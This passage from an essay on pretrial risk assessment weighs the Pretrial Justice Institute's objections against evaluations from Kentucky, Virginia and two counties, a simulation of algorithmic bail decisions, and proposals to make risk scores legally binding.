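The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US organisation that campaigns for bail reform, spent years encouraging courts to replace money bail with risk assessment. In February 2020 it announced that it no longer saw these tools as part of the solution. It argued that they rely on data shaped by racial inequality and so cannot be a basis for fair pretrial decisions. Later that year it explained its reasons more fully in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*.

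The institute's objection is close to Green's structural critique, and a better-calibrated score would not answer it. The evaluations support the objection only partly. Racial gaps grew in Kentucky's bail decisions and in some Virginia courts but changed little in Mecklenburg and Dane Counties, so the evaluations do not show that scores generally widened these gaps. They give stronger evidence against the promise that scores would greatly reduce detention, since Kentucky's gains were small and later faded, and Virginia's overall level of incarceration did not change.

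Supporters can reply that these places never really tried the tools, because judges remained free to ignore them. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which an algorithm that made the pretrial decisions could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population, and could also reduce racial gaps. But the simulation assumes that judges who depart from the algorithm are making mistakes, and many judges in Virginia seem to have been pursuing a different aim. And the Dane County estimates suggest that the tool's own recommendations would have done worse than the judges.

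Slobogin still defends risk assessment as a way to reduce incarceration. Like Louisiana's law, his scheme for parole boards gives a risk score legal force, but it presumes release at the minimum term, whereas Louisiana's law excludes people from parole. Kentucky's experience suggests how much such a presumption could matter, since full compliance there would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points instead of 4.

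A binding rule in favour of release would also have drawbacks. In Kentucky, missed hearings and pretrial crime rose even though releases increased only slightly. The Virginia simulations suggest that young defendants would also be worse off if courts had to follow high scores as strictly as low ones. A legislature could avoid that by making only release recommendations binding and leaving judges free to show leniency to everyone else, but it would have to accept that some of the young people judges released would reoffend.
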